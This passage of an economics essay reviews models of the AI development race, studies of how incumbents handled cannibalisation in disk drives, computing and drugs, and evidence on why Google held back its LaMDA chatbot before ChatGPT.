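Later models cover how much danger competition adds and whether firms could restrain themselves. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

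Delaying a release protects a large company's existing business from failures of its own product, but not from a disaster that a rival causes. The company therefore has reason to hold back only because of the extra danger its own release would add. This weakens the argument that having an existing business makes a firm careful.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the effects of a race between three frontier developers moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%. Each developer races partly because it bears only some of the danger that its speed adds, but the contest for the commercial prize matters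 more in most of Gan's calculations. At the racing speed, another month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points. Without the contest, a developer would accept that delay for a reduction of as little as 0.75 points.

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that developers would choose to race at that speed. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but it is not evidence that developers are racing. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 44% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, down from 65%.

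Firms might also restrain each other without a rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed speed. The risk of disaster rises as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety research, and a disaster ends both firms' profits for good. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind the paper mainly studies. If the risk is intermediate, the firms may race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, constant racing is no longer stable.

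In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from the intermediate range, both firms would be better off if both went slowly, but a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it also raced. Patient firms have more reason to hold back, because they care more about the profits that a disaster would end. A start-up that must impress investors within a year is, in effect, impatient, though Fudenberg and Koh assume both firms are equally patient.

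Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found in *Racing to the Precipice* that information increases risk. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other over time. In that setting, the threat of a race deters a firm from speeding up only if its rival would soon notice.

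The model by Choi and colleagues is the closest to an ordinary release decision. Two firms can each release now or spend a period on internal tests, and a firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half the market. As the chance of harm rises from a low level, the firms at first release earlier than would maximise their joint profit. At higher levels they may wait too long, each hoping to learn from the other's release. Premature release is more likely when the two AI systems are similar, because if one is safe the other probably is too, so a firm that waits will probably face an established rival.

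*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simplified AI race. Pairs of participants chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Contrary to the preregistered hypotheses, people chose Unsafe about equally often at the two higher maximums, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

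In a later exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people chose Unsafe more often when their opponent had just done so and when they were behind in the race. The first result was robust, but the second depended on which other variables the analysis included. If the second result holds for companies, a company that is behind would take more risk even if it had as much to lose as the leader. But the participants were individuals playing a game, and the risk they took fell only on themselves.

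The other recent work adds little about how incumbents and challengers differ. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical players, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states that choose between racing and pausing. Race models give good reason to expect competition to increase risk, but the claim that challengers take more risk than incumbents rests mainly on incumbents having existing business to lose and challengers having limited assets.

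### When the argument fails

A challenger can have a great deal to lose before it has much revenue, because V is the value of expected future profits. The San Francisco Fed's *Bank Franchise as a Stabilizing Force* notes that this value does not appear in a bank's accounts. Nor does it appear in the accounts of a young company whose customers have only begun to trust it. Suppose a start-up sells an AI system to hospitals and its prospects are worth 300. It has no other product, so a serious failure would destroy 90% of that value. With assets of 5, it would release the system only if the chance of failure were below 3.5%. A diversified incumbent might have a larger V but a much smaller s, especially if it released the product under another name.

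An incumbent may also gamble because its old business is already failing. J. Gan (2004) describes models in which competition reduces banks' franchise value. A bank whose franchise is worth little has less reason to avoid a risky bet. Gan also notes that waves of deregulation came before the US savings-and-loan crisis.

For an AI incumbent the change could be greater, because a successful release might save the old business. Suppose that business is worth 1,000 but will shrink to 100 unless the firm has a good AI product. A successful release preserves the 1,000 and earns another 10, so B is 910. If the product fails, the firm loses a fifth of the remaining 100 and pays 500 in damages. It will now release if the chance of failure is no more than 64%, close to the start-up's limit of 67%. Much as in the pre-emption models, protecting the old business gives the firm a reason to release.

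Finally, a careful incumbent can do more damage than a reckless start-up, because far more people use its products. Suppose the incumbent has 100 times as many users, so its failure would do 500 units of harm and the start-up's would do 5. The expected harm is then 3 units if the start-up releases with a 60% chance of failure, and 5 units if the incumbent releases with a 1% chance. Choi and colleagues also note that one flaw could disrupt banks, hospitals and government agencies at the same time if they all rely on a few AI models.

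Reach on that scale can make even a rich company judgment-proof. If a failure would do harm of 50,000 and the incumbent has assets of 2,000, it ignores the 48,000 it could not pay. With 200 of its existing business also at risk, it would accept a failure chance of up to 0.45%. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would accept only about 0.02%.

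## Statistical studies and company histories from earlier technologies

In the models, existing sales can delay an incumbent's new product and the threat of a rival can speed it up, but the models cannot show which effect is stronger at real companies. Igami measured both effects among makers of hard disk drives. Incumbents adopted a new kind of drive later than newcomers did, and cannibalisation accounted for more than half of the difference.

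### Disk drive makers, 1981 to 1998

Disk drives came in generations defined by the width of the disk: 14 inches, then 8, 5.25, 3.5 and 2.5. Igami compiled 1,378 yearly observations of 178 firms from *DISK/TREND Reports*, a trade publication that followed the industry from 1977 to 1999. Across generations, only about half of the incumbents ever made the next size of drive, and those that did started roughly two years after the newcomers.

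The detailed analysis covers the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. Makers of desktop computers could use either, so a firm that launched a 3.5-inch drive could expect to lose some sales of its 5.25-inch drives. Other generations went into different kinds of machine, such as mainframes or notebooks, so the cause of a delay would have been harder to identify.

Igami could not tell the possible causes apart using adoption dates alone, so he built a model of the whole industry. He first used prices and quantities to estimate how readily buyers switched between the two sizes of drive, which determined how much the new drive would cannibalise an incumbent's existing sales. He then worked out what the drives cost to make and how much profit a firm would earn with any given number of competitors. Profit from the new drive falls as more firms make it, which gives an incumbent a reason to start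 making it before its rivals do.

In the model, an incumbent decides each year whether to leave the industry, carry on with the old drive or pay a one-off cost to add the new one. Leaving aside exit and random differences between firms, it adds the new drive when:

**expected value of making both drives − expected value of making only the old one > one-off cost**

The values are expected future profits, discounted to the present. Cannibalisation reduces the left-hand side. Igami searched for the one-off costs that best explained which firms adopted the new drive and when.

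Igami then simulated the industry's history with one motive removed at a time. To remove cannibalisation, he split each incumbent into two independent firms, one selling old drives and the other free to develop new ones. To remove pre-emption, he made potential entrants ignore how many incumbents had already adopted, so incumbents could not discourage them by adopting first. Course notes on empirical economics, *Chapter 2 Introduction*, give the results from the 2017 journal version. Igami's 2013 draft reports similar simulations but measures the newcomers' lead differently, by comparing the percentage of each group that had adopted.

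| Simulation | Incumbents adopting within ten years | Newcomers' lead (number of firms) | Newcomers' lead in the 2013 draft (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All motives present | 6.30 | 6.45 | 10.3 |
| No cannibalisation | 8.95 | 2.80 | 5.3 |
| No pre-emption | 6.02 | 8.91 | 16.5 |

Cannibalisation explains at least 57% of the newcomers' lead, according to the journal version of Igami's paper, because the lead shrinks by that much without it. The lead shrinks by about half when measured as in the draft, so the finding does not depend much on how Igami measured the lead.

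Removing pre-emption widens the newcomers' lead by 38% but barely changes the number of incumbents that adopt. Most of the increase comes from about two extra newcomers, which enter because they ignore the incumbents already there. On these figures, cannibalisation slowed incumbents much more than the wish to keep newcomers out hurried them. The draft's test is broader because it also stops incumbents from trying to get ahead of one another, and it widens the lead by 59%.

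Igami also tested the common belief that old firms are bad at change, and estimated that incumbents had a substantial cost advantage. In the 2013 draft, he gave both groups the same one-off cost, which raised the incumbents' cost by 66%. No more than two incumbents then made the new drives at any time, and the newcomers' lead grew fivefold. But a newcomer's cost includes the price of entering the industry, most of which it could recover by selling the business. Without that part, the draft's estimated cost is 0.60 for a newcomer and 1.99 for an incumbent, in the model's units, so newcomers may have been better at the innovation itself.

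Timing also mattered. In the draft, an incumbent's chance of adopting in a given year rises to 37% around 1988, as demand surges, and then falls to 1%. By then about a dozen firms were making 3.5-inch drives, and another entrant could not expect to recover the cost of entering. An incumbent that waits for proof that a new product will sell may be too late to enter profitably, particularly if launching requires a large investment.

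*Chapter 2 Introduction* concludes that incumbents should let separate parts of the company decide about old and new products. This would bring the new product out sooner but not necessarily increase the company's profit. The incumbents in Igami's model already choose whatever maximises their total profit, which for some means waiting. A split would help shareholders only if it discouraged rivals, or if real managers were more timid than those in the model.

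Earlier adoption isn't always better for society either, since each firm that adopts pays the one-off cost again. In the draft, Igami simulated a patent, announced in advance, that let only the first group of adopters make 3.5-inch drives. Seven incumbents adopted immediately. Buyers lost 14% of their gains between 1981 and 1998, but spending on adoption fell by 65%, and the total benefit to society was 0.5% higher. However, the benefit after 1998 was lower, and society was worse off over the whole period.

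### Existing profits or existing customers

In *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Christensen (1997) reports that of 17 firms making disk drives in 1976, all except IBM's operation had failed or been taken over by 1995. He attributes this to the firms listening to their best customers. *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry* (2010), the online edition of a history he published in 1993, describes leading firms that worked hard on new components for their main customers but ignored a series of emerging markets.

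Christensen's best example is Seagate, a leading maker of 5.25-inch drives. It had working 3.5-inch prototypes by 1985, but shelved the project because the desktop computer makers who bought most of its drives wanted more storage rather than a smaller disk. A newcomer, Conner Peripherals, sold 3.5-inch drives for portable computers, where small size mattered. Seagate launched its own 3.5-inch drives in 1988 and sold them mostly to its existing desktop customers, who bought them in place of its 5.25-inch drives.

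According to Christensen, the fear of cannibalisation can therefore be self-fulfilling. A 3.5-inch drive sold to makers of portable computers would have replaced few of Seagate's existing sales. By the time Seagate launched the drive, it was good enough for desktops and took sales from the old one. The diversion share in the release rule depends partly on when a firm launches and whom it sells to. An incumbent that waits until its core customers want the new product will lose more of its existing revenue to that product.

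Christensen and Igami disagree about why incumbents waited. In Igami's model, firms foresee demand correctly and wait to protect profits they know the new product will take. Christensen argues that managers neglect a new market because their current customers have no use for the product. Both accounts predict that a separate unit would move sooner because it would have no old profits or customers to protect, so the success of such a unit wouldn't show which account is right. A better test is what an incumbent does when the new product would serve new customers and take few existing sales. A firm that only fears cannibalisation should launch it, but Christensen would expect the firm to overlook it.

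Igami suggests that much of what other researchers have called organisational inertia may be cannibalisation. His evidence supports this for the change to 3.5-inch drives, but his model does not account for managers who misjudge demand. If Seagate's managers expected the market for small drives to stay tiny, their delay would appear in the model as something else, such as a high cost of adopting the new drives.

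Christensen's theory has also done poorly outside disk drives. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015) notes that researchers had seldom tested the theory, and reports a survey of experts on 77 of the cases used to support it. In almost 40% of the cases, the experts thought the incumbents lacked the ability to respond. In a similar share, no disruptive newcomer had displaced the incumbents. Only seven cases fitted all four parts of the theory that the survey examined. Konno (2026) reviewed 149 documents on disruptive innovation and found basic issues still unresolved. Famous stories of incumbents ruined by their own caution are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, whether that caution supposedly came from loyalty to customers or fear of losing existing revenue.

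### IBM, Microsoft and the trouble with separate units

The usual advice to an incumbent with a threatened product is to set up a separate unit. IBM and Microsoft both did so, and both later merged the unit back into the old organisation. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson (2012) examined why in *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope*.

IBM dominated mainframe computers when it set up a division to make personal computers in the early 1980s. At first the division grew quickly into a $4 billion business, which would have made it the world's third-largest computer company had it been independent. Microsoft faced a similar challenge in the late 1990s, when web browsers threatened to weaken Windows by making the choice of operating system less important. Its new internet engineering group grew to more than 4,000 people, and its browser became the market leader.

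According to Bresnahan and colleagues, both companies were well managed, had the skills they needed, and recognised the new technology's importance soon enough. They had difficulty because some assets, such as a reputation for reliability or for using open or closed standards, belong to the whole company, however separate its units are. Customers apply such a reputation to everything sold under the company's name, so the new unit cannot avoid sharing it.

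Usually this helps, because a new unit with a trusted name has an advantage over a start-up. It becomes a burden when the two markets want different things. Suppose mainframe buyers pay for years of dependable service, while buyers of personal computers want the latest parts at a low price. If the company cuts corners to launch quickly, it alarms its mainframe customers, but if it tests everything to mainframe standards, it loses the new market to faster rivals. Economists call this a diseconomy of scope:

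**cost of running both businesses together > cost of the old business alone + cost of the new business alone**

Bresnahan and colleagues argue that when a company's old and new businesses have to share an asset, no reorganisation short of selling one of them can remove the conflict. The company cannot design pay and promotion so that the two sets of managers always agree, because each group does better when the asset suits its own market. Senior management must eventually give one side control or make both share it. The old business has a strong claim to control because it built the asset and still earns most of the money.

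At both companies, the old business prevailed. Conflict with the mainframe divisions forced IBM's personal computer division into strategic errors, and IBM lost its power to set the industry's standards. Microsoft kept its lead in browsers, but Bresnahan and colleagues judge that it gave up profitable opportunities on the internet to concentrate on Windows. Both companies remained extremely profitable in their old markets for some time afterwards.

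Cannibalisation contributed to both conflicts, but Bresnahan and colleagues treat it as a separate problem. At IBM, sharing assets was already causing problems before personal computers began to compete with its larger machines. The two causes are much harder to separate at Microsoft, because the browser affected the prospects of Windows from the start. Fear of reputation spillover can therefore lead an incumbent to restrain a new product even when that product takes no sales from the old one.

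Dosi (2012), in *Comment on "Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope"*, accepts the two histories but rejects the idea that the companies chose rationally. He compares that idea to the reasoning of Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who believed that whatever happened must have been for the best. IBM was used to making gradual improvements, producing parts itself and keeping its standards private, and a central committee coordinated its strategy. These habits suited mainframes. Dosi argues that they also shaped how managers saw the business, and that managers could not change them quickly even though IBM had all the individual skills it needed.

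Dosi thinks IBM could probably have kept both businesses as a loose holding company, with common ownership but no common strategy. Bresnahan and colleagues would presumably reply that customers would still have seen one IBM. The disagreement matters because if the conflict comes from incentives, an incumbent will change its behaviour when its revenues or rivals change. If it comes from habit, the company may stay cautious long after caution has stopped being profitable. Dosi notes that IBM's habits seem to have survived changes of leadership.

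### Buying the threat, or replacing one's own product

An incumbent can also protect existing revenue by buying the product that threatens it. *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), by Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma, examines this using data on drug development. Buyers were less likely to continue developing an acquired drug project if it treated the same disease in the same way as one of their own products.

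Companies drop drug projects for many reasons, including poor trial results, but two patterns suggest that some buyers dropped acquired projects to protect revenue from their existing drugs. Buyers dropped projects that competed with their own drugs more often than other acquired projects, and the difference was larger when the buyer faced little competition and when the patent on its existing drug had a long time left to run. A buyer whose patent is about to expire will soon lose much of that revenue to cheap copies anyway, so it gains little by stopping a replacement. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma also found that purchases of competing projects were unusually common just below the size at which companies must notify competition authorities.

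"Killer Acquisitions" (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) estimated that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the drug industry acquisitions in its sample were made to end the acquired company's project. The large majority had some other purpose. Buying a rival to end its project works best when the project is hard to copy. A drug company that buys the only promising treatment of its kind can remove the threat for years, but a search company that bought one chatbot developer and closed it would still face the others.

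Some incumbents do replace their own products. In *Organizing for Radical Product Innovation* (1998), Rajesh Chandy and Gerard Tellis surveyed managers in three high-technology industries about their firms' willingness to cannibalise, meaning to reduce the value of their own earlier investments. Willingness predicted a record of radical new products better than firm size did. But managers reported both the willingness and the product record, and those at firms with a string of successful new products may have remembered their colleagues as bolder than they were.

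Chandy and Tellis's *The Incumbent's Curse?* (2000) used historical records to trace the origins of radical innovations in consumer durables and office products. Before the Second World War most came from small firms and newcomers, but afterwards large incumbents introduced the majority. These results are consistent with Igami's finding that many incumbents did adopt, though more slowly than newcomers. They also make it unlikely that fear of losing existing sales usually stops incumbents from releasing radical products at all.

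An old product can even give its maker a reason to innovate. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (2011), Ronald Goettler and Brett Gordon estimated that Intel's computer processors would have improved 4.2% faster without a competitor. Processors last for years, so a monopolist can keep selling them only by making new ones good enough to replace those its customers already own. With no rival, it can also charge more for the improvement. Search adverts and seat licences keep earning money while the product stays the same, so they are more like the old profit in Arrow's model, and their owners have more reason to leave them unchanged.

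Cannibalisation can affect where a company expands as well as what it makes. Igami and Nathan Yang (2016) studied hamburger chains in Canada from 1970 to 2005. A chain that opens a second restaurant in a town takes customers from its first, but may also keep a rival out. They found that this trade-off was important in how local markets developed, and that researchers who ignore differences between towns will underestimate the effect of competition. Similarly, the markets that attract the most AI products may simply be the most profitable, so a rush of releases doesn't by itself prove that rivals forced incumbents to act.

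### From disk drives and browsers to AI

The figure for AI could be higher or lower than Igami's 57%. His model starts with 11 incumbents of equal size. When one of them launched a new drive, most of the old sales it displaced belonged to the other ten, yet cannibalisation still explained more than half of the newcomers' lead. A search company with most of the market would bear nearly all of the loss itself, but it would also have far more to gain by keeping a newcomer out. The comparison suggests that both motives are stronger for a dominant firm, though it doesn't show which has more effect.

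Delays in AI are probably shorter than in disk drives, where a manufacturer had to redesign its product and build new assembly lines, and a two-year delay was normal. Frontier developers often answer a rival's release within weeks, so waiting protects little of their old revenue. A software vendor whose customers have signed three-year contracts can wait longer, and disk drives may be a better guide to its behaviour than to that of frontier developers.

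The disk drive data also record only whether a firm shipped the new product. That suits a component that either fits a computer or does not, but an AI company can launch a product and still limit its use, for example with a high price. Such a company would count as an adopter by Igami's measure. A study of AI that recorded only release dates would therefore probably underestimate the effect of cannibalisation.

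IBM and Microsoft are closer to today's AI companies in one respect, because their new products carried a famous name. The two histories make it plausible that an established company would first give an AI team freedom and later bring it back under the control of the main business, but they can't show how often that happens. Bresnahan and colleagues chose the cases because they were important and well documented, and in both the old business won. Christensen's cases are unusual too. He chose disk drives partly because the industry changed so fast, so his firms had less time to adapt than most.

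To isolate the effect of cannibalisation in AI, researchers would need to know how much revenue each company had at risk before it had an AI product, and then compare what similar companies released. Surveys of AI use at work cannot provide this because they count customers who adopt AI, not sellers who withhold it. Contracts might offer a better test, as patents did for drugs. Researchers could compare vendors whose customers are locked in for three more years with vendors that have similar technology and customers but whose contracts are about to expire. If the first group released weaker AI agents, fear of losing existing revenue would be the most likely reason.

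## Why Google did not release a chatbot before ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but its leaders repeatedly refused to let the public use it. Evidence from the time points more strongly to fear for Google's reputation and doubts about the chatbot's quality than to fear of losing revenue from search adverts, which earned Google most of its money. Fear of losing that revenue may well have played a part, but there is little direct evidence for it.

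### Meena and LaMDA

The chatbot, first called Meena, began around 2018 as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google-owned YouTube. The fullest account of its early years is a March 2023 Wall Street Journal article, which Fox Business also published as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Some employees worried about the project because of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had to withdraw in 2016 after users goaded it into expressing support for Hitler.

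Google described its chatbot Meena in a 2020 research paper. The team also wanted to release the chatbot, at least in a limited way, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, an earlier language model that went to researchers first. Google's leaders refused. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, said they refused on the grounds that it did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. A Google spokesman said the chatbot had been through many reviews and that the reasons for not releasing it more widely had varied over the years.

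Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the Transformer (the design behind most modern language models), then joined De Freitas. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. From 2020, the two men looked for ways to build it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used each month for basic tasks such as checking the weather. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but executives would not allow a public demonstration.

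Pichai presented LaMDA at Google's annual conference in May 2021 with two recorded conversations in which it answered questions as Pluto and as a paper airplane. Later that year he asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay at Google, but did not promise to release the chatbot. They left and founded Character Technologies, which in 2022 released chatbots that play characters such as Socrates. Shazeer later said they had decided they would "probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

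*How AI Kingpins Lost the Chatbot War* links Google's refusal to put Meena into Assistant to executives' sensitivity after the company lost two ethics researchers. One was Timnit Gebru, a prominent figure in AI ethics, who said in late 2020 that Google had fired her after she refused to retract a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA. Google denied firing her and criticised the paper's rigour. The executives' sensitivity may explain later refusals, but the one Nemade described probably came before Gebru left.

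Another dispute followed in 2022, when engineer Blake Lemoine concluded that LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine, whom Google later fired, said the company had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference but dropped the plan once his views caused controversy inside the company. Google did launch a tightly restricted version around then, in an app called AI Test Kitchen. That is consistent with Lemoine's account if he meant a less restricted release.

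Before ChatGPT appeared, Google was also developing AI answers for its search engine, which threatened its search adverts, but it had not released them. Elizabeth Reid, its vice president of search, said the company had been demonstrating search pages with AI-generated responses internally since early 2022.

### From the December meeting to Bard

About a week after ChatGPT's release, Google employees asked at a staff meeting whether the company had missed an opportunity with LaMDA. According to a CNBC article republished by Newsio (2022), Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, said that Google had similar technology but that mistakes would harm it more, because people have to be able to trust its answers. Dean said Google faced much more "reputational risk" than a small start-up and was moving more conservatively.

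Dean also said the technology was not ready for a broad release. He said language models could make things up, such as a claim that elephants lay the largest eggs of any animal. He called accuracy especially important for anything resembling search, and named bias, toxicity and safety as problems for other uses. In that one meeting, the two executives gave three of the four possible reasons for holding back, but CNBC did not report them giving the fourth, lost advertising.

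By December 2022, Google's managers had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times. Pichai had disrupted the work of many teams to respond to the threat, according to a memo and a recording the newspaper obtained. Google moved staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to develop and release AI products before a conference in May 2023. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, returned for meetings about the strategy, according to AI News (2023).

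In January 2023 the New York Times described an internal presentation on how Google would speed up releases. Through a fast-track review called the "Green Lane", Google would push the employees who checked AI systems for fairness and ethical problems to approve them sooner. It would also look for ways to let development teams review their own products, and would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. In interviews carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), six current and former employees of Google and Meta described pressure to move faster that could push safety concerns aside.

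Publicly, Google still stressed caution. Fortune (2023) quoted a spokeswoman as saying that the company was testing its AI internally to make sure it was "helpful and safe". In the same week, CNBC revealed a memo with instructions for one AI team to prioritize a response to ChatGPT.

Google announced that response, a chatbot called Bard built on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release and the day before Microsoft presented its new Bing chatbot. The company said it often reassessed its conditions for releasing products, and that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect because of the excitement about chatbots. Its advertising for Bard included a false statement about the James Webb Space Telescope, which preceded the $100 billion fall in Alphabet's market value.

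The loss was around 8% of the company's value, which suggests that executives had reason to fear an embarrassing mistake. But the fall can't be attributed to reputational damage alone, because Microsoft presented its chatbot the same week, and investors may also have concluded that Google was falling behind or that its search business was in danger.

At another staff meeting in early March, employees questioned Pichai about the "demoralizing" demonstration, and he assured them that Bard was an AI companion and not search (Mollman, 2023). Later that month, less than four months after ChatGPT's release, Google opened Bard to people who signed up. According to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Google Reportedly Overruled a Risk Assessment to Launch Bard AI* (Rowe, 2023), thousands of employees saw internal messages in February that warned about Bard, and in March Google's leaders overruled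 an official risk assessment to launch it.

### Pichai's account in 2026

In April 2026, Pichai gave his own explanation on Cheeky Pint, an interview programme hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison. He said that with LaMDA, Google had already conceived the product that ChatGPT became. But he said the version he saw was "a lot more toxic", and Google "couldn't have possibly put it out at that time". He added that years of measuring search quality had perhaps given Google a higher standard for what it could release.

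Pichai also said Google had not put any version of LaMDA through the whole process of reinforcement learning from human feedback, so it had constrained the version in AI Test Kitchen. In this process, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. He thought Google might also have missed a signal that OpenAI got from its work on programming tools, where it could see how fast its models were improving.

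This fits what Dean told employees in 2022 about invented facts and toxicity. But in 2022 the executives talked openly about the danger to Google's reputation, while in 2026 Pichai talked about product quality. He mentioned neither advertising nor the cost of running a chatbot when he answered Collison's question about LaMDA. By then Google had caught up with its rivals, and high standards were a more flattering explanation for its delay than fear of losing money.

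Even if LaMDA was unready, that doesn't explain why it was still unready in late 2022, since Google had the researchers, the computing power and several years to improve it. A company that badly wanted to release a chatbot would presumably have put more people to work on the missing training, and Google did move teams onto AI products once ChatGPT appeared. Fear of losing advertising revenue or of embarrassment could have made the work a low priority, and so partly caused the poor quality. A simpler possible explanation, suggested by the signal Pichai missed, is that Google did not realise how much people would want a chatbot.

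Google may also have been slow for no strategic reason. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2023) argued that slowness can come from "inertia and bloat" rather than caution. This resembles Dosi's view that IBM's habits shaped what its managers could see.

### Evidence that advertising mattered

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Grant and Metz wrote that Google might be reluctant to replace search with a chatbot, because chatbots were poorly suited to showing the digital adverts that brought in more than 80% of its revenue. They quoted Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee, as saying that Google had "a business model issue" because people who get a perfect answer don't click on adverts. Fortune (2022) similarly argued that Alphabet had little to gain from rushing out a product that could cannibalise its revenue.

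These accounts describe Google's incentive accurately, but they don't show that it determined Google's decisions. Awadallah was explaining the business from outside the company, and ran a start-up building similar technology. The memo and recording that Grant and Metz obtained were about Google's response to ChatGPT, while the point about adverts came from the reporters and Awadallah.

Current and former employees, and other people familiar with the matter, told The Wall Street Journal that years of controversy had made executives wary of the harm public AI demonstrations could do to Google's reputation and its search-advertising business. This is the best evidence that advertising was a factor in the decision, but it can be read in two ways. Executives may have feared cannibalisation, in which people would click fewer adverts if a chatbot answered their questions well. Or they may have feared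 reputation spillover, in which a chatbot's mistakes would make people trust Google less and search with it less. The second reading fits better with the earlier controversies, which were about bias, accuracy and claims of sentience.

Internal documents could help to settle this, and the US government's antitrust case over Google search has made many of them public. But the case was mainly about the contracts that made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers, not about LaMDA. Most exhibits listed in the US Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC [2020]* (2025) date from 2023 or later, and none of the titles mentions Meena, LaMDA or Bard. The list covers only the 2025 hearing on remedies, so exhibits from the 2023 trial may reveal more. The absence of a revealing document also proves little because Google failed to preserve some evidence. The US District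 Court for the District of Columbia (2025) noted this failure in its remedies ruling but did not punish Google for it.

The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025) cites a document about the short answers that Google was already placing above its links. According to the plaintiffs, the document shows that by 2019 these answers had significantly reduced clicks on ordinary web results. Google therefore knew before it refused to release Meena that a good answer could keep people from clicking. But Google earns nothing directly from links to ordinary web pages, so the finding does not show that it lost advertising revenue. Google also kept showing the answers, which suggests it did not have a general policy of withholding anything that reduced clicks.

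In the second document, Google described its own "innovator's dilemma". It said that its measures of success rewarded only small improvements to search, but that without dramatic changes it might not stay competitive for long. The plaintiffs used this to argue that Google innovates more when it faces more competition. The document also supports a version of the revenue explanation in which nobody has to decide to protect advertising, because a team rewarded for small gains in search will not propose replacing it. The filing does not date the document, though, so it may describe Google's thinking after ChatGPT's release.

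Fortune (2023) reported that Google's executives, testifying at the company's antitrust trial in autumn 2023, resisted the idea that large language models were the future. Judge Amit Mehta later wrote that no witness there had described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge's Google antitrust ruling singes but doesn't burn search giant*.

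If executives saw no serious threat even in 2023, they are unlikely to have held LaMDA back in 2020 mainly to protect search. Google also had a legal reason to exaggerate the threat, since a company with strong new competitors looks less like a monopolist. But Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told the court that dominance in search gave Google an advantage in AI, so Google also had a reason to play down the connection between search and AI. Google's testimony is also hard to reconcile with the "code red" of ten months earlier.

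### Comparing the four explanations

Google's refusals before ChatGPT are more informative than its rush afterwards, because the proposals it refused would have put different amounts of advertising at risk. Giving outside researchers access to Meena would have lost Google almost no advertising. Using LaMDA in Assistant would probably have lost it little, at least while people mostly asked Assistant about the weather and their appointments. If lost advertising had been the main concern, Google should have agreed to both and resisted only a general chatbot or AI answers in search, but it refused all of the team's proposals.

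Fear of showing rivals what was possible probably does not explain why Google held back even a limited release, because Google had already published both the Transformer and a paper on Meena.

Google's fear for its reputation explains these refusals better. Researchers could have published embarrassing conversations, and bad answers from Assistant would have reached millions of homes under Google's name. Dean also gave this reason at the time, in a meeting with employees, where he had less need to impress the public. Admitting this was slightly awkward, since he could have spoken only of users' safety.

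Character Technologies is a rough comparison. Two of the people who built LaMDA released its chatbot, which used similar technology, about a year after leaving Google, so the technology was good enough for some kind of public product. The start-up had neither search adverts nor a famous name to protect, so its decision is not evidence of which of the two held Google back. An invented fact also does less damage coming from a chatbot that plays characters such as Socrates than from one that people treat as a source of information. The comparison is therefore consistent with Pichai's argument that Google needed a higher standard.

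Safety was at least the official reason for one refusal, and Google had procedures to support it. Google's *Responsible AI* describes risk assessments, ethics reviews and executive accountability. The company's behaviour in early 2023 suggests that these procedures constrained it less once a rival had launched. Google said it had made LaMDA safer and more accurate over the years, which might have justified a shorter review. But if Bloomberg's account is right, Google overruled a risk assessment of the product itself, which is harder to justify by those improvements.

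The evidence on cost is the weakest. eMarketer's *ChatGPT has major issues that startups and Big Tech alike should care* (late 2022) listed high computing costs and difficulty making money among the problems of such systems. Cost would matter more to a company with billions of users than to OpenAI, which had about a million ChatGPT users in early December. Pichai told Collison that Google had developed its own AI chips because it lacked the capacity to offer speech recognition to two billion people, so its managers certainly thought about scale, but he did not apply the point to LaMDA.

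All four explanations predict that Google would release a chatbot faster after ChatGPT came out, so the speed of its response is not proof, as it is often taken to be, that Google had been protecting its advertising revenue.

| Explanation | Why ChatGPT would have sped up Google's release | Evidence besides speed |
|---|---|---|
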